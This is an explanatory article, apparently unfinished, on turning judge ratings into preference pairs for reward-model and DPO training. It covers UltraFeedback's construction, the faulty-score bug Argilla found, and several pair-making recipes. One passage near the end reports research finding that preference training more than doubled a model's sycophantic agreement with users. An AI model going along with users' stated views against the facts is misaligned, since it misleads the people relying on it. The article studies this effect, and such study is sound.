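# Turning quality ratings into preference pairs: threshold rules and probabilistic comparison models

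## Why are ratings turned into preference pairs at all?

Preference learning is the stage of training in which developers use judgements of a language model's answers to make helpful and truthful answers more frequent. By this stage, the model has already learned to write fluently from a very large body of text. The judge, which may be a person or another language model, either gives a single response a rating (or score) on a fixed numerical scale or picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Many datasets contain ratings, but the most common training methods need preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". To use ratings with these methods, developers have to convert them into pairs, usually by labelling the higher-rated response "chosen".

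### One prompt, two responses

*ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind a large dataset of machine-rated answers, includes a typical example. A user asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model, suggests the morning or afternoon and refers the user to a healthcare professional. GPT-4 recommends taking them with a meal that contains healthy fats, adds that morning may be better than night because vitamin D might affect sleep, and also mentions a healthcare professional. GPT-4 is also the judge, and it rates how closely each answer follows the instruction on a scale from 1 to 5. It gives Falcon's answer a 3, because it lacks detail, and GPT-4's answer a 4.

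GPT-4's answer, y, has a rating s(y) of 4, and Falcon's answer, z, has a rating s(z) of 3. The score gap s(y) − s(z) is 1, which is positive, so the threshold rule makes y the chosen response and z the rejected one. The training record contains the prompt, the chosen text and the rejected text, but not the ratings. Pairs rated 2 and 1, or 5 and 1, would give records of the same form. Two more models answered the vitamin D question and both scored 5, so the rule produces no record from that pair.

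### Absolute and relative feedback

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, describe ratings as absolute feedback and comparisons as relative feedback. Ratings score the quality of each response, which helps developers see where a model is strong or weak, but judges find it hard to choose a score when the instruction is complex (the paper's example is a poem about roses and a lake in Shakespearean style). Comparing two responses is easy even then, but it doesn't show how much better one is than the other.

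Ratings also produce more preference pairs for the same money than direct comparisons do. Rating k responses yields up to k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so five ratings can produce ten. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a cheap model at the time, and $600 for 46,500 comparisons. Each comparison took two queries because they showed the model every pair in both orders to guard against a bias toward one position.

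The main argument for comparisons is that they are easier to make than ratings. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note that people often find it far easier to express a preference than to assign calibrated scores, where a 4 means the same thing from one response to the next. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert makes the related point that people and models can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write the better one.

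Neither argument supports converting ratings into pairs, though. Once a judge has produced the ratings, conversion saves no effort. The reason for converting them is the training methods that use the data.

Those methods were developed around comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work that tuned language models on human preferences for translation, summarisation, story-telling and instruction following, mostly using the same procedure. Researchers collected comparisons and fitted a reward model to them, which gives each response a number that can be used to predict preferences. They then used reinforcement learning to shift the policy, the language model in training, toward responses with high predicted reward. They also penalised the policy for moving away from the reference policy, a fixed copy of the model from which training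 started. Without this penalty, the policy can drift toward responses unlike any in the comparison data, where the reward model is no longer accurate.

A developer can train a reward model directly on ratings. Bansal and colleagues also trained one this way, rescaling the scores from 1–7 to 0–1 and minimising the squared difference between the model's output and the score. Lambert describes the pairwise format as a convention, and lists alternatives such as thumbs-up labels on single responses and written critiques. But by Lambert's account, almost everyone trains on pairs with a plain chosen/rejected label and keeps the ratings separately. Zephyr-7B and Tülu 3, two open chatbots of an earlier generation, learned from such pairs, as *Helpful or Safe?* reports. Developers therefore turn ratings into pairs partly out of habit, and partly because pairwise losses have a tidy statistical basis.

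### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward-model loss

To learn from comparisons one needs a comparison model, a formula for the probability that one response beats another. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Pukdee and colleagues still describe as the predominant approach. It supposes that every response y to a prompt has a hidden quality r(y), and that y beats z with probability

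P(y beats z) = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))] = σ(r(y) − r(z)).

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at t = 0. (The other classical option, Thurstone's model, has a Gaussian curve in place of the logistic one, as *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) sets out.)

The formula uses only the difference in quality between two responses, so adding 10 to the quality of every response to a prompt leaves every probability unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a reward model's raw output as an absolute utility. A judge's 4 out of 5 is supposed to mean "nearly right", but a reward of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the reward for another response to the same prompt.

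Nobody observes the hidden quality, so developers fit a reward model to stand in for it. For a pair with y chosen and z rejected, the loss (the quantity that training makes small) is

−log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

averaged over all pairs in the dataset. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded outcome. If the model gives both responses the same reward, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it puts the chosen response ahead by 1, the loss falls to 0.31, and at 3 ahead it is about 0.05. If it puts the chosen response behind by 1, the loss is 1.31. Training moves the two rewards apart in the direction of the label.

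### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues eliminated the need for the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the reinforcement-learning goal described above, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the policy π and the reference policy π₀ spread their probability over possible responses. A larger β penalizes that difference more strongly.

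The best policy for this goal has a known form:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where all probabilities are conditional on the prompt and Z is a constant, one for each prompt, that makes them sum to 1. In words, the best policy takes the reference policy and tilts it toward high-reward responses, more steeply when β is small. One can solve this equation for the reward:

r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z.

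Calculating Z would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But the Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z cancels. Put what remains into the reward-model loss, and the result is the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β log[π(z)/π₀(z)] ).

The first logarithm measures how much more probable the chosen response is under the policy than under the reference policy, and the second measures the same for the rejected response. The loss falls as the first increases relative to the second. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the constraint is no longer an explicit penalty term but is implicit in the reference policy, which supplies the baseline for both ratios.

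β works as an exchange rate between movement and preference. For the policy to express a win probability of 0.73, the difference between the two logarithms has to reach 1/β. With β = 0.5 that is 2, so the odds between the two responses must shift by a factor of about 7. With β = 0.1 it is 10, and the factor is about 22,000. A large β therefore keeps the policy close to its starting point, because a small movement already counts as a strong preference.

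Each training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Rafailov and colleagues show that the push is large when the implicit reward, β log[π/π₀], favours the rejected response, and shrinks as the chosen response gets further ahead. When they removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

Neither of these losses has any place for a rating. Each takes two responses and the information that the first one won.

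### The threshold rule as a limiting case

Stated formally, the threshold rule is a function of the score gap d = s(y) − s(z):

label(y, z) = 1 if d > 0, and 0 if d < 0,

where 1 means that y is the chosen response and 0 that z is. At d = 0, a tie, the rule gives no label. A stricter version sets a minimum gap m. It makes y chosen when d > m, makes z chosen when d < −m, and leaves out the pairs in between.

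The Bradley-Terry rule can take the same gap as its input, with ratings in the place of hidden qualities. Points on a rating scale and units of r are different things, however, so the gap needs a conversion factor. Call it the temperature T, a positive number, and let

P(y beats z) = σ(d/T).

The table gives this probability for three gaps. When a dataset averages whole-number ratings on four separately rated aspects, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, the smallest nonzero gap is 0.25. Cui and colleagues averaged ratings this way for one version of their reward model. The vitamin D pair has a gap of 1.

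| Temperature | Gap 0.25 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| T = 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| T = 0.05 | 0.99 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| T → 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At temperature 1, the smallest rating gap gives odds not far from a coin toss, and about one comparison in four would go to Falcon's vitamin D answer. Whether 1 is the right temperature for a particular judge has to be tested, because a five-point scale doesn't determine it.

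The bottom row follows from the formula σ(d/T) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)). As T shrinks to 0, exp(−d/T) goes to 0 if d is positive, so the probability goes to 1. If d is negative, exp(−d/T) grows without bound and the probability goes to 0. If d is exactly 0, the probability is one half at every temperature, while the threshold rule gives no value. The two rules agree for every other d, so the threshold rule is the Bradley-Terry rule at zero temperature, except at ties. The threshold rule with a minimum gap gives the same labels on the pairs it keeps.

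*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) works with soft labels, which give a probability of winning, such as 0.7, and notes that a threshold easily converts them to binary labels. The binary label alone is not enough to recover the original probability.

Threshold labels are an odd match for the losses trained on them. Rafailov and colleagues derive the reward-model loss, and then DPO, for comparisons drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Suppose judges compared responses y and z a hundred times, and y's true win probability was 0.73. About 73 records would have y as the chosen response and 27 would have z. The average loss over those records is smallest when the reward gap is 1, because σ(1) = 0.73, and the 27 contrary records keep the gap from growing further. Real datasets seldom repeat a pair, but the same balance holds across many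 pairs of similar quality. A threshold rule produces no such contrary records. If it is applied a hundred times to a response rated 4 and one rated 3, the 4 wins every time, and the loss on those records keeps falling as the reward gap widens. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) describes this as an implicit target probability of 1, which only an infinite reward gap attains.

Pukdee and colleagues point out that standard practice assumes the Bradley-Terry model, although real comparisons may not follow it. Converted ratings are an unusual case because the scores are visible and determine the winner, whereas the model assumes that the scores are hidden and the winner is partly random. Noise in the judge's ratings does add some randomness to the labels, but it enters before the ratings are converted and may not have the logistic shape that both losses depend on.

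## How do the main datasets make pairs from scores?

The threshold rule picks a winner between two scored responses. When a prompt has four scored responses, a developer must also decide which of the six possible pairs to keep and, if the judge gave each response more than one score, which score to compare. Developers have made these choices differently for UltraFeedback, the dataset that contains the vitamin D question, so the same ratings have produced several training sets, some of which contradict each other.

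### Building UltraFeedback

Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. They used all of TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and the FalseQA training set, whose questions rest on false premises. They sampled 10,000 prompts each from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat and 20,000 from ShareGPT, and took the rest from FLAN, a large collection of conventional language tasks. Including TruthfulQA later caused problems because developers also use it to evaluate finished models.

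For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. The pool included several sizes of the same model, such as LLaMA2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that answers in a similar style would differ in quality. If all the answers in one style came from strong models, a reward model could learn to reward the style and ignore the content. The researchers also varied the instructions on how the models should behave, such as admitting uncertainty or sticking to known facts. In total, they collected 255,864 responses.

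GPT-4 then rated each response from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Truthfulness means that the content is right, and honesty means that the response expresses doubt where it should. Each aspect had its own prompt describing what every score means. On instruction-following, for example, a response gets a 3 if it meets some requirements and neglects others, and a 5 if it meets them all. GPT-4 had to give a reason for each rating, and it rated all four responses to a prompt together. Rating them together helps when turning ratings into pairs, because the threshold rule only compares responses to the same prompt, and GPT-4 saw those side by side when it scored them.

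UltraFeedback also contains an overall score from a separate procedure. Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 to act as a teacher, critique a response, suggest improvements, and then score its overall quality from 1 to 10. The prompt mentioned the same four aspects but left GPT-4 to decide how much weight to give each. GPT-4 was shown only one response at a time, so the difference between a 7 and an 8 could reflect a change in its standard between queries.

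None of the four aspects is safety, and Cui and colleagues did not set out to include safety-oriented conversations. *Helpful or Safe?* tested how this affected the pairs by re-scoring 500 of them with other reward models. Two general-purpose models ranked the chosen response higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a scorer trained on safety data did so in only 45.2%, slightly below chance. The choice of aspects therefore favoured one idea of a good answer before anyone converted the ratings into pairs.

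### Four responses, several recipes

An invented prompt with four rated responses makes the recipes easier to compare.

| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |

Response C does what the user asked and is very useful, but it gets some facts wrong and sounds overconfident. A judge who cares most about usefulness could still like it best overall, as the judge in this example does.

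Cui and colleagues made the first conversion themselves, to train a reward model called UltraRM. They averaged the four aspect scores and compared every pair of responses to the same prompt. In the example, A and B each rank above C, and all three rank above D. A and B have the same average, so that pair gets no label. With four responses per prompt, the full dataset allows about 384,000 pairs, and UltraRM's training set contains 340,025 from UltraFeedback. Ties probably account for most of the difference. The training loss also used the score gap as the margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the other's.

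In *ZEPHYR*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face kept only one pair per prompt to train Zephyr-7B. They used the response with the highest mean score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They picked at random, rather than always rejecting the lowest-scored response, to get more varied pairs and make the DPO task harder.

Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation tools, examined the data that Hugging Face released and found that the ranking used the overall score from the critiques, although "mean score" suggests the average of the four aspects. In the example, C has the highest overall score, 9, so it is the chosen response in the training record. The rejected response is A, B or D, each with a probability of one third.

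Argilla then made its own version, described in *Introducing Notus*. It took the response with the highest aspect average as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from those with a lower average. In the example, A and B tie for the highest average, so a tie-break has to decide which is chosen. If A is chosen, B can't be the rejected response because its average isn't lower, and the rejected response is drawn from C and D.

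So from the same texts and ratings, Hugging Face's recipe can produce a record with C chosen over A, and Argilla's can produce one with A chosen over C. DPO would raise C's probability relative to A's with the first record and lower it with the second.

Argilla later released two more versions, listed in its *preference datasets for dpo*. One leaves out the TruthfulQA prompts. The other builds on that version and keeps every rejected response for each chosen one, so a prompt can contribute up to three pairs. If A is the chosen response, the example would give the pairs A over C and A over D.

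Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used Argilla's method with newer responses and a newer judge, GPT-4o. Given the same ratings for the four invented responses, the possible pairs would be the same as Argilla's.

### The faulty overall scores

Argilla changed the recipe because of an error in the data. Its staff sorted the chosen responses by rating and found that some of the top-rated ones were bad. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the critiques that came with these responses were highly negative, but the scores were very high, in most cases a 10. The staff found hundreds of these cases, reported the bug to UltraFeedback's developers and told the Hugging Face team. They later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

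A single error of this kind can do a lot of damage under Hugging Face's recipe, which uses the highest-scoring response as the chosen one. If response D had a 10 instead of its 5, it would become the chosen response, and every possible record for the prompt would teach the model to prefer D to a better answer. If UltraRM's recipe used overall scores, the same error would reverse three of the six pairs. Argilla also noticed that chosen responses with higher overall scores tended to come from weaker models, as one would expect if bad answers were getting top scores.

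When Argilla ranked the responses by aspect average, the chosen response changed in around 30,000 of about 63,000 prompts, or nearly half. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would pick the same response out of four a quarter of the time, and the choice would change in about 47,000 prompts.

The bug can't explain most of these changes. Each faulty score belongs to one prompt, so 2,000 of them could change the chosen response in at most 2,000 prompts. The other 28,000 or so changes must have other causes. One is that the two scores weight the aspects differently, as with response C. Another is that GPT-4 gave the overall scores one response at a time, and its standard may have drifted. Two recipes can also break a tie for first place differently, without any real disagreement about quality. Argilla's count doesn't separate these causes, which matters because switching between two equally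 good responses does little harm, but switching from A to C alters what the model learns about truthfulness.

Cui and colleagues trained one version of UltraRM on the aspect averages and another on the overall scores, then checked how often each agreed with human preferences on four datasets. The version trained on averages agreed 71.0% of the time, and the version trained on overall scores 69.9%. About three quarters of the difference came from WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between answers to questions, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%.

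WebGPT is probably the most informative of the four tests because neither version had trained on it. The datasets behind the other three tests supplied more than half of the training pairs for both versions, and this overlap would hide a difference in the quality of the UltraFeedback labels. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate ratings for each aspect are more precise, or that rating four responses together keeps the standard consistent. The faulty 10s are another possible reason. They are rare, but a 10 on a bad response would usually affect all three of its pairs, with a large gap each time.

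### Notus against Zephyr

To test whether its version of the data was better, Argilla used it to train Notus-7B. Notus started from the same checkpoint as Zephyr-7B, which had been trained to follow instructions but not yet on preferences. Both models were then trained with DPO, Zephyr on pairs ranked by overall score and Notus on pairs ranked by average aspect score.

| Benchmark | Zephyr-7B | Notus-7B |
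|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate, %) | 90.60 | 91.42 |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| Seven academic tests (average, %) | 52.15 | 52.89 |

In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers in short conversations. Notus is ahead of Zephyr on AlpacaEval by 0.82 percentage points, or about seven questions. Tunstall and colleagues report a standard error of 1.03 points for Zephyr's result, so the gap could easily come from the choice of questions. Zephyr is ahead on MT-Bench by a similarly small amount.

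The academic average is harder to interpret because it includes TruthfulQA, and both models had trained on prompts from that test. Zephyr scored 57.45 on it and Notus 54.37. Without TruthfulQA, Notus's lead grows from 0.7 points to about 1.4. Notus did better on five of the six remaining tests, including school mathematics problems (15.16 against 12.74), and slightly worse on the sixth. This is the best evidence for the new labels, though it's modest.

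The comparison was better controlled than most comparisons between published models, but not perfectly. Argilla's model card gives the preference data as the only difference between the two models, but its longer account lists a few others: a warm-up setting that had been missing from Hugging Face's configuration files, a discrepancy over the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the model's weights), new code for loading the data, and different hardware. These changes are small, but so are the differences in the results. Argilla also reports results for only one finished model, so we can't tell how much they would vary if it repeated the training.

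Even with identical training settings, the comparison would not show why one dataset was better, because Argilla changed the score, excluded ties and redrew the rejected responses at random, all at once. Argilla did not test the overall scores with the errors repaired, and called it an open question whether those would work better or worse than the averages.

The comparison does show that a developer can replace the chosen response in nearly half of the prompts and get almost the same benchmark results. Many of the replacements may have been between responses of similar quality, or the benchmarks may be too coarse to detect the difference. A more recent experiment on a related task, *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), had a similar outcome. Three judges scored 15,406 UltraFeedback responses in five formats, including a yes/no verdict, a 1–5 rating and a 0–100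 score. Gondara and colleagues used the scores to select training examples and fine-tuned 66 models. The format strongly affected how finely a judge could separate the best responses. Models trained on selected examples beat models trained on random ones, but the experiment could not detect any ranking among the formats. It selected single responses to imitate, so the result may not carry over to preference pairs.

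### Why newer datasets reject the worst response

Recent work has paid more attention to the rejected response. For Olmo 3, its next family of open models, the Allen Institute for AI first tried to update the UltraFeedback procedure by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using newer models to write the responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the new pairs did not improve on the older OLMo 2 preference data and even made the trained model worse.

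The developers suspected that the responses had become too good. When almost every model in the pool is strong, the best response and a random other one may differ too little for a model to learn much from the pair. They therefore made sure that weaker models always contributed some of the responses to each prompt, and they used the worst response as the rejected one instead of drawing it at random, as the older recipe had. The resulting pairs clearly outperformed the OLMo 2 data. In the invented example, this recipe would always give A or B over D, and the contested pair of A and C would never appear.

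Tunstall and colleagues did the opposite in 2023, when they avoided the lowest-scored response to make the task harder. Their pool included models as weak as Alpaca-7B, so a random draw often produced a large contrast anyway. With the newer pool, a large contrast was no longer guaranteed.

Nearly half of the Olmo 3 preference data uses no scores. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the data contains 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, 125,000 pairs without a judge, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. For the pairs without a judge, a large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the chosen response and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected response. The label depends only on which model wrote the response, so a pair is mislabeled if the small model gives the better answer.

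The method, called delta learning, relies more on the difference between the two responses than on the quality of the chosen one. *Olmo 3* includes a direct test with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. When the developers trained it to imitate the large model's responses, the average fell to 64.5, because the model had already learned from better examples. When they instead used those responses as the chosen ones in DPO pairs, with the small model's as the rejected ones, the average rose from 70.3 to 72.9.

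Both the judge and the large model tend to favour long answers, so these pairs can also teach a model to be wordy. For ordinary chat prompts and longer conversations, the developers kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

### ActiveUltraFeedback

To find the worst response to reject, the judge has to rate every response. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) try to get a similar contrast with only two ratings per prompt by picking the two responses before the judge rates them.

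The procedure starts with responses from 30 open models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. A reward model uses a group of small networks to score each response. The mean of their scores is the predicted quality, and the spread is the uncertainty of that prediction. Each response then has a plausible range of rewards, from a low estimate to a high one.

Melikidze and colleagues propose two ways of using these ranges. DeltaUCB looks for the pair with the largest possible gap, and does so by maximising

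σ(high estimate for y − low estimate for z).

If the range for y is 0.5 to 1.5 and the range for z is −1.2 to −0.8, the largest possible gap is 2.7, which gives y an optimistic 0.94 chance of winning. The other method, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws a random value from each response's range and picks the response with the highest value, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. Uncertain responses have wide ranges, so DRTS sometimes selects them even when their predicted quality is average, and the reward model learns more about them.

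The judge, Qwen3 235B, then rates the two responses on UltraFeedback's four aspects. The response with the higher average becomes the chosen one, which is the threshold rule again. The new pairs go into the dataset, the reward model trains on everything collected so far, and the process repeats with the next 64 prompts.

The ratings differ slightly from UltraFeedback's. The judge is a language model, which assigns a probability to each digit before it writes one, and Melikidze and colleagues use these probabilities to calculate an expected rating. If the judge gives a 4 a probability of 0.7 and a 5 a probability of 0.3, the rating is 4.3. Another response might get 4.1, although the judge would have written a 4 for both. In their tests, using expected ratings removed all ties, which had made up 14.7% of pairs with whole-number ratings.

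They compared several recipes on the UltraFeedback prompts. For each one, they trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and the last column is for RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

| Recipe | Ratings per prompt | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
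|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 4 | 3.7 | 29.5 |
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four over a random other | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best of 30 over worst of 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The recipe used for Zephyr and Notus does no better here than comparing two random responses. Taking the best of four responses improves the chosen response, but apparently helps DPO little unless the rejected response is also much worse. The recipes designed to produce a large contrast between the two responses all give DPO gains about three times as large.

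The size of that advantage is hard to interpret because the best-over-worst recipe had 30 responses to choose from and the older recipe only four, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rejecting the worst. The gains were also uneven. Best-over-worst beat the older recipe by about 22 points on AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of the chat benchmark, and by 11 on TruthfulQA, but it was slightly behind on mathematics and on following precise instructions. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated their own methods with five random seeds, the average DPO gains were 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB. Those gains are roughly level with best-over-worst, which is a good result for methods that use two ratings instead of 30.

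Pairing a large model with a small one gave the highest DPO gain without any ratings, but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since every pair comes from the same two models. A reward model trained on such pairs may learn to tell Qwen3 32B from Qwen3 0.6B, which is of little use for comparing answers from other models. The recipe also did much worse with two alternatives to DPO.

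The benchmark gain may also depend on the particular models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tried other pairs of models as the sources of chosen and rejected responses. Averaged over those pairs, the gain was about half a point for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and 0.14 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Labels that ignore the content of a response can also have side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model goes along with a user's stated view when it shouldn't. The rate more than doubled during DPO. Training on the large-over-small pairs alone led to a higher rate than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone, even though neither set was meant to teach agreement.

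## What does the rule s(y) > s(z) assume?

The UltraFeedback recipes use different scores and keep different pairs, but they all end by labeling the higher-scoring response as chosen. That label is certain to be right only if all of the following are true.

- One number captures the quality of a response.
- The judge uses the scale in the same way for both responses.
- The scores contain no error.
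- Any gap, however small, settles which response is better.
- Preferences are transitive: if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.
- Everyone would put the two responses in the same order.

On its own, the rule uses only the order of the two scores, so it doesn't matter whether a 4 is slightly better than a 3 or much better. Developers who average scores for several aspects before comparing, as Argilla did for Notus, must also assume that the steps between scale points are equal and that everyone agrees how much each aspect should count.

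### One standard for both responses

Researchers who study educational and psychological tests have long had to separate the quality of an answer from the habits of the person marking it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply one of their tools, the many-facet Rasch model, to language models. It describes how likely a judge is to give a score of k instead of k − 1:

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

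Here θ is the quality of the item the judge is rating, δ is how hard it is to score well on this aspect, α is the judge's severity, and τₖ is the additional difficulty of reaching score k.

If the same judge rates y and z on the same aspect, then δ, α and the hurdles are the same for both. A severe judge lowers both ratings, but the better response still gets the higher rating on average. If a lenient judge rates y and a severe one rates z, the difference in severity can reverse the order. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about leaderboards, where a model can outrank a better one because its judge was more lenient.

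UltraFeedback avoids the problem for its aspect ratings because GPT-4 rated all four responses to a prompt together. But a single judge can still rate some responses more leniently than others. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate social media comments for hatefulness on a ten-question form. The models differed from human raters in severity, and their ratings were sensitive to the order of the questions and the group a comment was about.

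Ratings of answer quality could go wrong in a similar way to ratings of hatefulness if the judge is generous to long or confident responses. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that judges may favour certain positions, lengths and styles. A half-point bonus for length would be enough to reverse any pair whose aspect averages should differ by 0.25.

Ratings of the same answer also vary from one judge to the next. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. For open-ended questions from MT-Bench, it was 0.90 for panels of people and 0.63 for panels of language models. The rule's assumption that scores are free of error is therefore false, and scores from language models, which produce most of the ratings, contain more error than scores from people.

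### Small gaps and circular preferences

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested how dependable judges are when two texts are close in quality. They used reading passages and student essays that people had already rated, so they knew roughly how far apart in quality each pair was. Six small language models compared every pair twice, once in each order.

When GPT-5.4-mini compared the reading passages in both presentation orders, it picked the same text both times in 96% of the most distant quarter of pairs, but in only 66% of the closest quarter. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 96% and 57%. When the texts were close, the order often decided the winner. These were direct comparisons, not ratings, but if a judge can't reliably separate two similar texts side by side, we have little reason to trust a difference of a quarter of a point between their average ratings.

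The rule enforces transitivity as well as assuming it. Because numbers are ordered, labels made from one set of scores are always transitive, even if the preferences behind them are not. Suppose three users rank three answers, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Two of the three users prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. If every user gives 3 points to their favourite, 2 to the next and 1 to the last, each answer averages 2, and the rule applied to these averages produces no labels.

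Individual judges seldom contradict themselves this badly. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested judges from 2024 on groups of four responses and found at least one inconsistent comparison in 11.7% of groups for GPT-4o and 20.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the inconsistencies involved ties: the judge called x and y equal, and y and z equal, but preferred x to z. Brocai and Becker also traced most inconsistencies to ties. For every judge on both sets of texts, they found a rate of 0.0% for true cycles, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

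The inconsistencies with ties are weak evidence against a single scale of quality. If x is slightly better than y, and y slightly better than z, a judge may miss both small differences and still notice the larger one between x and z. Stronger judges also tend to be more consistent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports intransitivity rates of at most 2.6% for GPT-4o and up to 23.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on how a verdict was derived from the judge's output. Transitivity is therefore among the safer assumptions on the list for one capable judge, though it is less safe when the scores represent a group of people who want different things.

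### Ordinal scores and averages

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal because they show who finished ahead of whom, but not by how much. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences.

Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, as *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) explains in a discussion of user surveys. Researchers often treat them as interval data because they look like ordinary numbers. UltraFeedback's description of its instruction-following scale doesn't establish that the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

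Uneven spacing between scale points makes no difference when the rule compares two single scores, but it can change the result when the rule compares averages. Suppose responses E and F have equal ratings on every aspect except truthfulness and helpfulness, where E has a 5 and a 2 and F has two 4s. E averages 3.5 on these two aspects and F averages 4, so F wins. Now suppose a top mark is much harder to earn than the others, so that the five scale points stand for qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. E's average becomes 4.5 while F's stays at 4, so E wins, even though the ratings and the order of the scale points haven't changed.

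More ratings would not solve this. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* cites earlier work by Liddell and Kruschke to argue that averaging ordinal ratings doesn't turn them into interval data. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* warns that treating ordinal ratings as interval data produces systematic reversals that more data doesn't remove.

Sachdeva and Boudol found a more serious fault in some scales. Each score should be harder to reach than the one below, so the hurdles τₖ should rise from one score to the next. On three of their ten questions, the hurdles showed no consistent order. When two neighbouring hurdles are reversed, the score between them is not the most likely one at any level of quality, so it doesn't mark a distinct level.

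In the Rasch model, the average rating rises with quality even when the hurdles are disordered, so the rule s(y) > s(z) can still hold, but the five levels can't be treated as evenly spaced. Checking whether judges agree wouldn't reveal the disorder, because the language models agreed closely on most of the questions, including one with disordered hurdles.

### How the weights decide the winner

Responses A and C from the four-response example show the effect of the weights. A is rated 5, 5, 4 and 4 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and C is rated 5, 3, 3 and 5. With equal weights, no change in the spacing of the scale can put C ahead, because both have two 5s and A's other two ratings are 4s while C's are 3s.

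Changing the weights can. Put a weight of w on each of instruction-following and helpfulness, and 0.5 − w on each of truthfulness and honesty, so that the four weights add up to 1. The scores are then

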